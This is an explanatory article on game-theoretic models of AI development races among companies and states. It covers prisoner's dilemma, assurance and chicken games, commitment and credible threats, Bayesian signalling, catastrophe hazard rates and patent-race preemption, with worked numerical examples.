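# Game-theoretic models of escalation and commitment in AI development races

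## What the models assume: players, moves, threats and beliefs

Game-theoretic models of AI races describe companies or states that compete to build advanced AI, where each one's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A race is a competition in which developers or states gain from reaching an AI capability before a rival. Unlike in an ordinary commercial contest, haste by any one competitor may cause a catastrophe, which in these models means an event that comes from AI development and destroys the payoffs of all players. Much of the theory concerns escalation, a sequence of moves in which each side answers the other's extra speed or risk with more of its own. It also concerns commitment, a pledge or act that restricts a player's later choices or penalizes the player for breaking the pledge.

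The mathematics used in these models is older than the study of AI races. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) traces it to John von Neumann and John Nash. In 1928, von Neumann described games as sequences of moves and then reduced them to a single stage at which all players choose at once. Nash proposed equilibrium as a general solution in 1951. Cold War strategists used the same tools to think about nuclear deterrence.

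In a simple model of an AI race, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study two countries that each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They assume that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thought on most economic and military tasks, and that both countries have the same information and judge the benefits and risks alike. The model's assumptions can all be disputed. For instance, it treats each country as a single decision-maker, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), who model a similar choice between racing and pausing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, concede that a ruling party facing an election may favour policies that run against the country's long-term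 interest.

### Three payoff tables

The examples use two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Each either races, putting speed ahead of safety work, or holds back. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. In each table, Alder chooses the row and Birch the column, and Alder's payoff comes first in every cell. A best response is the choice with the highest payoff for a company, given what the other does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither company gains by changing its own choice alone.

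Most people who call a race unavoidable have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these numbers to set out that view, then argue against it.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Birch holds back, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for Alder whatever Birch does, and the same reasoning applies to Birch. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Talk achieves little in such a race, because two companies that sincerely agree to hold back each still have a reason to cheat. Something outside the payoff table, such as a penalty, has to remove that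 reason.

The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, changes the order of the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at this order by arguing that a mutual race is more dangerous, winning alone less decisive, and cooperation more valuable than advocates of racing assume.

| Assurance game | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
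| **Alder races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now Alder's best response is to copy Birch. Both holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Alder's choice depends on what it expects Birch to do. If p is the probability that Birch holds back, then holding back is worth 5p to Alder on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better once p exceeds one third. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each company holds back with probability one third, leaving the other indifferent.) Two companies can end up racing though neither wants to, just because each doubts the other. The remedy is also different. A forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that a treaty in this game strictly needs no enforcement, since nobody gains by breaking it, and that the hard part is verification.

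Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to put little weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to determine the equilibria, but how much trust Alder needs depends on the numbers themselves. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 4 keeps the order the same but increases the trust threshold from one third to one half.

In chicken, a mutual race is the worst outcome for both companies, where in the prisoner's dilemma it is only the second worst.

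| Chicken | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 1 | −4, −4 |

Here each company wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In one equilibrium Alder races and Birch yields, and in another Birch races and Alder yields. In a third, each company holds back with a probability of five sixths, so there is a 1 in 36 chance that both race. In this kind of race, a company benefits from seeming unable to stop, but the outcome is disastrous if both manage to seem that way.

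Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for the trust dilemma, while in the forum essay the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt as the chance of catastrophe rises. Real situations may fit more than one game. For *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model matched 604 strategic AI risks to six standard games. Each risk fitted three of them on average, though the researchers had asked the model to be generous.

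### Threats, promises and the order of moves

In all three tables the companies choose without seeing each other's moves. Suppose instead that the payoffs are those of chicken, but Alder moves first and Birch sees the move before replying. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last decision and working towards the first. If Alder has raced, Birch gets 1 by holding back and −4 by racing, so it holds back. If Alder has held back, Birch gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it races. Alder can foresee both replies, so it expects 4 from racing and 1 from holding back. Alder therefore races and Birch holds back.

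To prevent this, Birch announces beforehand that it will race if Alder does. If Alder believed the announcement, it would hold back, because it would get 1 by holding back and −4 by racing. But Alder can work out that once it has raced, carrying out the threat would lower Birch's payoff from 1 to −4, so the threat is empty. A threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the time came.

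The ordinary definition of equilibrium allows empty threats. If Birch plans to race no matter what, Alder's best response is to hold back, and if Alder holds back, Birch's best response is to race. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, because Birch never has to carry out its threat. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every threat and promise is also rational to carry out at each later point. Birch's plan does not meet this requirement, because racing would not be its best response if Alder raced.

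Birch can change its own incentives. In the classic treatment, *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that a bargainer often gains by giving up options, since freedom "may be freedom to capitulate". He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees the bet can only take the offer or leave it.

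Birch can copy the buyer. Before Alder moves, Birch signs a public contract that imposes a penalty of 6 if Alder races and Birch does not. Yielding would then leave Birch with 1 − 6 = −5, which is worse than the −4 it gets if both race, so its threat to race is credible. Alder holds back and gets 1. Birch then races, gets 4 and never pays the penalty. If the penalty were below 5, Birch would still yield and would also have to pay it.

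In Schelling's terms, Birch might make a plain commitment, which fixes a course of action and amounts to moving first, or a threat, which fixes a reaction and works only on a rival who still has a choice to make. Either can fail. If the companies bind themselves at the same time, like Schelling's bargainers whose final offers cross in the post, each learns too late that the other is also bound, and in chicken both get a payoff of −4. A contract may also be less binding than it looks, since Alder could pay the third party to release Birch from it.

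Promises have the same logic. If the prisoner's dilemma is played in sequence and Alder moves first, Birch will race whatever Alder does, so Alder races too. Birch needs no contract to convince Alder that it will answer a race with a race, because it would want to anyway; Schelling would call that a warning. But it does need to bind itself to answer restraint with restraint, and a penalty of more than 1 for breaking that promise is enough. Alder then gets 3 from holding back and 2 from racing, so it holds back, Birch keeps its word, and both are better off.

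Enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish a breach and some way to detect one. Detection is harder when there is a monitoring lag, the delay before one player learns what the other has done. Schelling allows for trust without an enforcer when the parties expect to keep dealing with each other or can split one large bargain into small steps. But he found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and he thought that who can do so, and how, was mainly an empirical question. His confidence in the idea of binding oneself came partly from practice. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls thinking of it as a student and then seeing it work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

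### What a company believes about its rival

So far Alder has known Birch's payoffs, but in reality it would have to guess them. A player's type is a fact about it that rivals cannot observe directly, such as its resolve or willingness to stop. Suppose that in the assurance game Birch is either willing and will hold back, or determined and will race regardless. Alder puts the chance that Birch is willing at 20 per cent. That is below the one-third threshold for holding back, so Alder plans to race.

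Then Birch postpones a product and gives safety as the reason. Alder reckons that a willing company would do this 60 per cent of the time and a determined one 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because its product was late anyway. Bayes' rule says how far to revise the original belief. Out of 100 rivals like Birch, 20 would be willing, and 12 of those would postpone. The other 80 would be determined, and 16 of those would postpone. Of the 28 that postpone, 12 are willing:

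(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

Alder's belief is now 43 per cent, which is above the threshold, so its best choice is now to hold back. If Birch had launched on time, Alder's belief would have fallen to 11 per cent by the same calculation.

In a game, unlike a forecast, Birch can change its behaviour to mislead Alder. A determined Birch gets 3 if Alder holds back and only 1 if Alder races, so if it learns how Alder interprets delays, it has an incentive to stage one. Once determined companies postpone as often as willing ones, a postponement gives Alder no information and its belief stays at 20 per cent. Alder can tell the two types apart only by conduct that lowers a determined company's payoff more than a willing one's, which is one reason why costly commitments matter even when nobody is making a threat. Many race models leave out this kind of signalling and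 the differences in belief behind it. Abraham and colleagues give both countries identical perceptions, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of a catastrophe as an objective quantity, listing differing beliefs as a possible extension.

### Risk that builds up over time

A payoff of −4 represents the whole danger of a mutual race as one number. Models that run over months or years need a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If Alder's racing carries a hazard of 1 per cent a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 for one month and 0.99¹², or 0.886, for twelve. The yearly risk is therefore 11.4 per cent. This is slightly less than 12 per cent because each later month adds risk only if the catastrophe has not already happened. For a monthly rate h, the risk over n months is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

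If Birch races as well, it adds an independent risk of 1 per cent a month. The yearly risk rises to 21.4 per cent, and each company bears all of it. If Alder alone stops, the yearly risk falls only to 11.4 per cent, and Alder gives up its entire chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues assign racing a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly, that is about 1.35 per cent a month over a one-year race, or 0.45 per cent a month over a three-year race. Whether a slower race is safer depends on whether the risk comes with each month that passes or with each step up in capability. The total alone does not show which is the case.

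### Kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about AI races comes from theoretical models, whose conclusions follow from their assumptions and can reverse when those assumptions change. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In his analysis, repeating the game makes the outcome worse, as does allowing preemptive strikes, but adding cumulative, shared risks could make cooperation possible. Cobben and colleagues, by contrast, note that repetition can sustain cooperation through reputation. These findings can both be right because the effect of repetition depends on which game is repeated and what the players can do to each other between rounds.

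A calibrated calculation puts real-world estimates into a theoretical model. Roussel and colleagues, for example, use a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, which they chose in the light of surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. Under their formula for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a state does best to answer a pause with a pause only if the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the value of winning. With a 5 per cent chance, which is nearer the usual median forecast for outright extinction, that threshold rises to about 2.9 times. Such calculations are good at showing which inputs matter, but they cannot be more reliable than the surveys behind them.

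Experiments show what players do when the researcher sets the payoffs. In the game that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an unsafe move earns more than a safe one in every round, and two unsafe companies earn more in the round than two safe ones. The dilemma arises because each company may lose everything at the end, with a probability that grows with the number of unsafe moves it has made. Two companies that are always safe earn 59 points for every 68 that two always-unsafe companies would earn if nothing went wrong, so mutual safety earns more on average once the maximum risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on language models in the same game. Neither experiment can establish that a company's board faces payoffs like these. The models that Cobben and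 colleagues tested missed the socially best action in 39 per cent of cases, but they were advising a third party and had nothing of their own at stake.

Companies' actual conduct involves real stakes, which experiments lack. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reporting that the company broke this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. In Schelling's terms, this looks like a promise without a sufficient penalty for breaking it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the penalty was too small, rivals' progress had given the company more to lose by keeping the promise, or the company had changed its mind about the research.

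## One-shot models: how much safety rivals give up

Developers usually choose something between racing flat out and holding back completely. They can test a model for six weeks or six months, for example. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, therefore lets each team choose how much safety to give up. It was published as a technical report and became a journal article in 2016. Most later models of a single, simultaneous choice keep its basic trade-off but change the losses from a catastrophe.

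### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winning AI succeeds with probability equal to its team's safety level and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

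A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe when e = 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that Alder leads Birch by Δ (delta). If Alder's safety level is s, Birch can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If Birch lets Alder win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Birch therefore gains by overtaking when

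s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

Alder's equilibrium safety level is Δ/e, the highest level at which Birch has no reason to overtake. If Δ/e is 1 or more, Alder can choose complete safety without giving Birch a reason to overtake.

If Alder's capability is 0.8, Birch's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, Alder's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. Birch would get 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting Alder win, so it has no reason to overtake and stays behind. If Alder tried a safety level of 0.5, Birch could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get from Alder's victory.

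Alder would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution. Alder would then have got 1 and Birch 0.5, instead of the 0.4 and 0.2 they get in the race, so their combined cuts in safety benefit neither team. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach such a point by escalation, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the other's cuts, but the model's equations describe only the end point.

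### Information and the number of teams

The same model gives different risks when teams know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now has a riskier AI. Teams therefore choose s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of information was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

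In the intermediate case each team knows only its own capability. Its safety level is then c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams are more careful. Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of catastrophe when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
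| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing teams' capabilities never makes the race safer than knowing nothing about them. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the other parameters. Public knowledge is safer in the first two columns, but with µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams face a 42 per cent risk when capabilities are public and 33 per cent when they are private. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

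Extra teams usually increase the risk because they narrow the gap between the leading teams. Private knowledge is again the exception. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

Secrecy can be harmful when teams can watch each other and respond, which the teams in this model cannot do. The result therefore does not establish that AI companies should hide their progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means holding capability growth below its maximum so that safety work can keep up.

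The payoffs matter more for what follows, because a team gets 0 both from a catastrophe and from losing to its worst enemy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the zero applies to every firm, so a catastrophe hurts them all equally. But no team can regard a catastrophe as worse than losing to a rival it hates. If a catastrophe is worth −C instead of 0, the argument about overtaking gives Alder a safety level of Δ(1 + C)/e. In the example, C = 1 doubles Alder's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and C = 1.5 raises it to 1. Fear of a catastrophe makes Birch less willing to take risks to overtake, so Alder can be more careful.

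### When a shared cost changes the game

Abraham and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, model two countries that each choose either to accelerate AGI development or to be cautious. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. When both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, a separate term for catastrophe.

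If both countries are cautious and one then accelerates alone, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average from the higher chance, but loses c by accelerating. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual caution is an equilibrium, and the game is a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game above.

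Take A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. Being first is worth 60 more than being second, but accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by only 0.2, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12. A 15 per cent chance of losing more than 80 would outweigh that gain. The gain can never exceed half the difference between A and B, because a country already has an even chance of coming first when both are cautious.

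Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium no matter how large c is, because once one country accelerates, both lose c anyway, and the other still gains 12 by joining in. This follows from the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the things a later model might change. Suppose instead that each country loses 8 if one accelerates and 25 if both do. Accelerating alone then gains a country 12 − 8 = 4, but joining a rival changes its payoff by 12 − 17 = −5, so the game becomes chicken. If the losses are 15 and 30, each country does best to hold back whatever the other does.

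*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the opposite objection to this result by describing a race in which players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

### Four worlds and the price of a pause

Roussel and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field. As in the 2013 model, precautions slow a state down and only the winner's safety matters. A state that pauses is completely safe, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins.

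A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, is 1 if the winner takes all and 0 if losing is as good as winning. A catastrophe costs each state C, which can be larger than 1. The last two variables determine who wins. If the frontrunner leads the laggard by Δ and both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A slight lead is almost decisive when σ (sigma) is small, but the outcome gets closer to a coin toss as σ grows. Racing against a paused state is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability.

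Comparing the payoffs gives two thresholds for each state. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state does best to answer a pause with a pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1,

and to pause even though its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1.

The table applies these to a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1. The frontrunner leads by 0.2, so it has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both rivals make the same choice.

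| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Frontrunner | any C | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the resulting equilibria into four "worlds". If two equally capable states put C below 1.6, they are in Preemption, and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where it is an equilibrium for both to pause or for both to race. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, and both pause. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap in capability. With the lead in the table and a C between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

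A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the 1.6 threshold to 0.8, and doubling σ has nearly the same effect. In the equations, σ only sets how much a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chances of winning. The paper interprets σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but somebody always wins in the model. The model therefore shows that states race less when racing is an unreliable way to win, not that they race less when they doubt ASI can exist.

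Two other assumptions affect the thresholds. The first is that one state still wins safely after a mutual pause, so the pause resembles a slow and careful race more than a ban. The second is that speed is tied to risk, so lowering the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent also cuts the speed gained by racing by two-thirds. This is why the threshold for equal states rises only to 2.9. It would be 6.8 if racing were just as fast at the lower risk.

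The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of ASI. These are good evidence of growing concern, but they do not show that any government considers catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.

### More firms, fewer resources each

There are few states in the race, but the number of companies can change, and governments can influence it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Extra teams also added risk in the 2013 model, by narrowing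 the leader's margin, but in this model they add risk even when all firms are equally able.

The paper also identifies a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. The firms still race when it is negative.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose Alder values a safe success of its own at 20, a safe success by Birch at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. The chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever wins. Alder's expected payoff is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16 if it wins and −30 if Birch wins. Alder would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if Birch is going to build it, Alder would rather build it first. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda likewise explains that staying out of the market does not protect a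 firm from the catastrophe.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. A regulator who limits computing power in a concentrated industry could therefore increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, devices that commit firms to a course, and a cautious public competitor can each help in some environments. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, the others slow down in response. This would also give a self-interested company a reason to ask for regulation, since it wouldn't have to cut safety to keep up if the same rule bound everyone.

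### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

The case for racing often starts from the claim that restraint cannot last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other might. Hunter Ash argues that deterrence fails because building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has succeeded, so on this view restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is far above 50 per cent.

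Katzke and Futerman argue against racing while accepting the racers' own premises that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care most about survival. They say the advantage would be decisive only if ASI brought a sudden leap in power and undermined nuclear deterrence. But rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The risk of losing control of ASI is also, in theory, highest when the leap is sudden. And a government that kept control would hold so much power at home that democracy might not survive. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race and should race only if it expects others to.

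That argument is effective against anyone who holds both premises. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a gradual economic and military advantage, though that person also has less reason to race. The danger to democracy is the hardest of the three to represent in a payoff table, because the people who decide whether to build ASI may be the ones who would gain the power.

The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns the dispute into a single inequality. If nobody builds ASI, both sides get 0. Winning is worth W and losing −W, where W is now the size of the prize. A catastrophe costs D, and q is the chance that the winner loses control. A side that races alone expects (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium, once

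q > W / (W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, as Ash supposes. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The payoff from losing does not appear in the formula, so making defeat worse cannot turn this trust problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

But it does change how much the sides need to trust each other. Let q be 15 per cent and D nine times W. Racing alone then leaves a side 0.5W worse off than mutual restraint, and being the only one to hold back leaves it 0.85W worse off than a mutual race. It should hold back only if it is at least 63 per cent sure that the other side will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 77 per cent. So Aschenbrenner's point about fear holds even if the point about temptation is wrong.

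At a 15 per cent risk, the essay's formula requires a catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, whereas Roussel and colleagues' model requires a ratio of only 1.6 for equal states. Most of the difference arises because Roussel and colleagues measure the catastrophe against defeat, while the essay measures it against mutual restraint. On the essay's scale, their ratio is 4.2. The rest arises because their model gives a pausing state an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races, which makes racing alone less attractive.

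The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether racing alone, with its risk of catastrophe, is better than mutual restraint. A commenter on the essay observes that an individual leader who hopes ASI will defeat ageing might value winning very highly, and so could face a prisoner's dilemma even if the country as a whole does not. The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Its author accepts that if a loser's misaligned AI could do so too, then at high enough risks each side would do best to pause whatever the other did. As in the RAND model, mutual racing stays an equilibrium only if a second racer adds little danger.

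### Should the laggard race?

A laggard has less to lose by pausing, because it would probably lose anyway, but it also has more reason to gamble. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard in the table above has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races while the frontrunner pauses. When C = 1, the full payoffs are as follows, with the frontrunner's first.

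| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.26 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.60, −0.05 |

The laggard does better by racing whether the frontrunner races or pauses. The frontrunner would like to pause if the laggard did, but it can work out that the laggard will race, so it races too.

In this model, even a laggard with almost no chance of winning races against a paused frontrunner unless C is above about 4.2. Racing multiplies its small chance of winning but adds little danger, because only the winner can cause a catastrophe and the laggard is still unlikely to win.

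*Pause from Behind Losing Heroically*, another forum essay, recommends the opposite, that the laggard stop and prove to the leader that it has stopped. The argument assumes that the laggard cannot catch up at current speeds, that the leader will not slow down enough on its own for it to do so, that the laggard would rather live under the leader than have AI take over, and that coming second brings no reward. If all four assumptions hold, the laggard will lose either way and can only affect the risk of an AI takeover. Any chance that the leader will pause in response therefore makes the laggard's pause worthwhile, even if the laggard thinks that risk is small. The leader can safely pause in return if it would notice the laggard starting again, could still stay ahead, and expects no new technique to erase its lead.

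These conditions are hard to meet. A rival a few months behind might catch up by luck, and a second-best ASI could be very valuable if defence were easier than attack. The essay's author mostly abandoned the argument in May 2026, saying that progress might not be smooth enough for it to hold and that a short pause probably would not solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

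Much of this dispute depends on the laggard's chance of winning and the value of second place. If the laggard has a real chance and second place is worthless, it has good reason to gamble. If it has no chance, the dispute is about whether its pause would cause the leader to pause. The payoff table can't be used to settle this, because neither state sees the other's choice before making its own.

### What a single simultaneous choice leaves out

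Suppose that, with the same payoffs, the laggard chooses first and the frontrunner sees the choice. The frontrunner then matches the laggard's choice, so the laggard gets −0.05 by racing and 0.12 by pausing. The laggard does best to pause, and both states are better off than in the simultaneous game. But once the frontrunner has paused, the laggard could get 0.26 by starting to race again. Its pause works only if it is binding or if the frontrunner would notice a restart in time to respond.

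The 2013 model has the same gap. Birch gets 0.2 in the example because Alder has to guard against being overtaken. If Birch could first bind itself to complete safety, Alder could be completely safe too, and Birch would get 0.5.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. In a simultaneous game, racing can be the best response to an expected race, but one side's decision to race cannot cause the other's.

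Abraham and colleagues add time by letting two countries choose in every round until AGI arrives. With the earlier gain of 12 and a shared cost of 8, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and the countries' choices don't affect what they earn before then. If each country must fix its strategy for the whole race, both still accelerate.

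If the two countries can react to each other, each can promise to be cautious until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. A country that cheats gains a one-round head start, worth only 1.2 on average because AGI will probably not arrive in that round. But cheating also starts a race that eventually leaves it 8 worse off. Mutual caution is therefore an equilibrium, provided that each country discovers cheating after a single round.

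A one-shot model also has no end date for a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a game played over time, a state would pause only until the benefit of more safety work fell below the benefit of moving before its rival.

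## Deploying first: preemption under a shared risk

Preemption means acting earlier than one would without a rival, so that the rival does not act first. Economists worked out its logic by studying patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery gets the patent. Models of AI deployment build on this work because it shows when competition makes a firm hurry and when it makes the firm give up, although no firm in the patent-race models can cause a catastrophe.

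### Patent races

In Loury's *Market structure and innovation* (1979), each firm makes a single investment at the start, and a bigger investment gives it a better chance of discovery in every later month. When more rivals enter, each firm invests less, but the first discovery comes sooner because more firms are searching. In Lee and Wilde's *Market structure and innovation: a reformulation* (1980), firms instead pay running costs until one of them wins, and each does more research when it has more rivals. The effect of competition on each firm's effort can therefore depend on whether firms pay for research up front or as they go.

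In both models, a firm's past research does not affect its current chance of discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that this is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. In their simplest alternative, experience raises a firm's chance of discovery, every firm works at the same fixed pace, and two firms that both stay to the end would both expect to lose money. A head start of any size then decides the outcome. If both firms stayed in, the leader would be the first to reach the point where finishing is worthwhile even against competition, and from then on it would never quit, so the follower would have to. The follower foresees this and drops out at once.

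Competition continues if the follower can jump ahead, either by getting lucky in an early stage of the research or by catching up before the leader notices. Suppose Alder needs one more unit of research to finish and Birch needs two. In each period, a firm can do one unit at a cost of 1 or two units at a cost of 3, without seeing what the other is doing. The patent is worth 10. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more total research wins, and a tie gives each an even chance.

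If Alder were certain to do only one unit, Birch would spend 3 to draw level and win 5 on average. If Alder were certain to do two units, Birch would quit, and Alder would then have done better with one. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. Alder does one unit 60 per cent of the time, and Birch quits 60 per cent of the time. Birch nets 0 on average and Alder nets 7, compared with the 9 Alder would net if Birch were sure to quit. A firm that is two or more units behind always quits. As the monitoring lag shrinks towards zero, even the smallest lead becomes decisive again.

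Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on each player's patience, efficiency and distance from the finish, and on how much it values the prize. When they added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and effort rose as the gap closed. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes a race in which one player mainly wants to stop the other from winning, and finds that this motive gives it a strategic advantage. An AI company that races because it distrusts its rival has this kind of motive.

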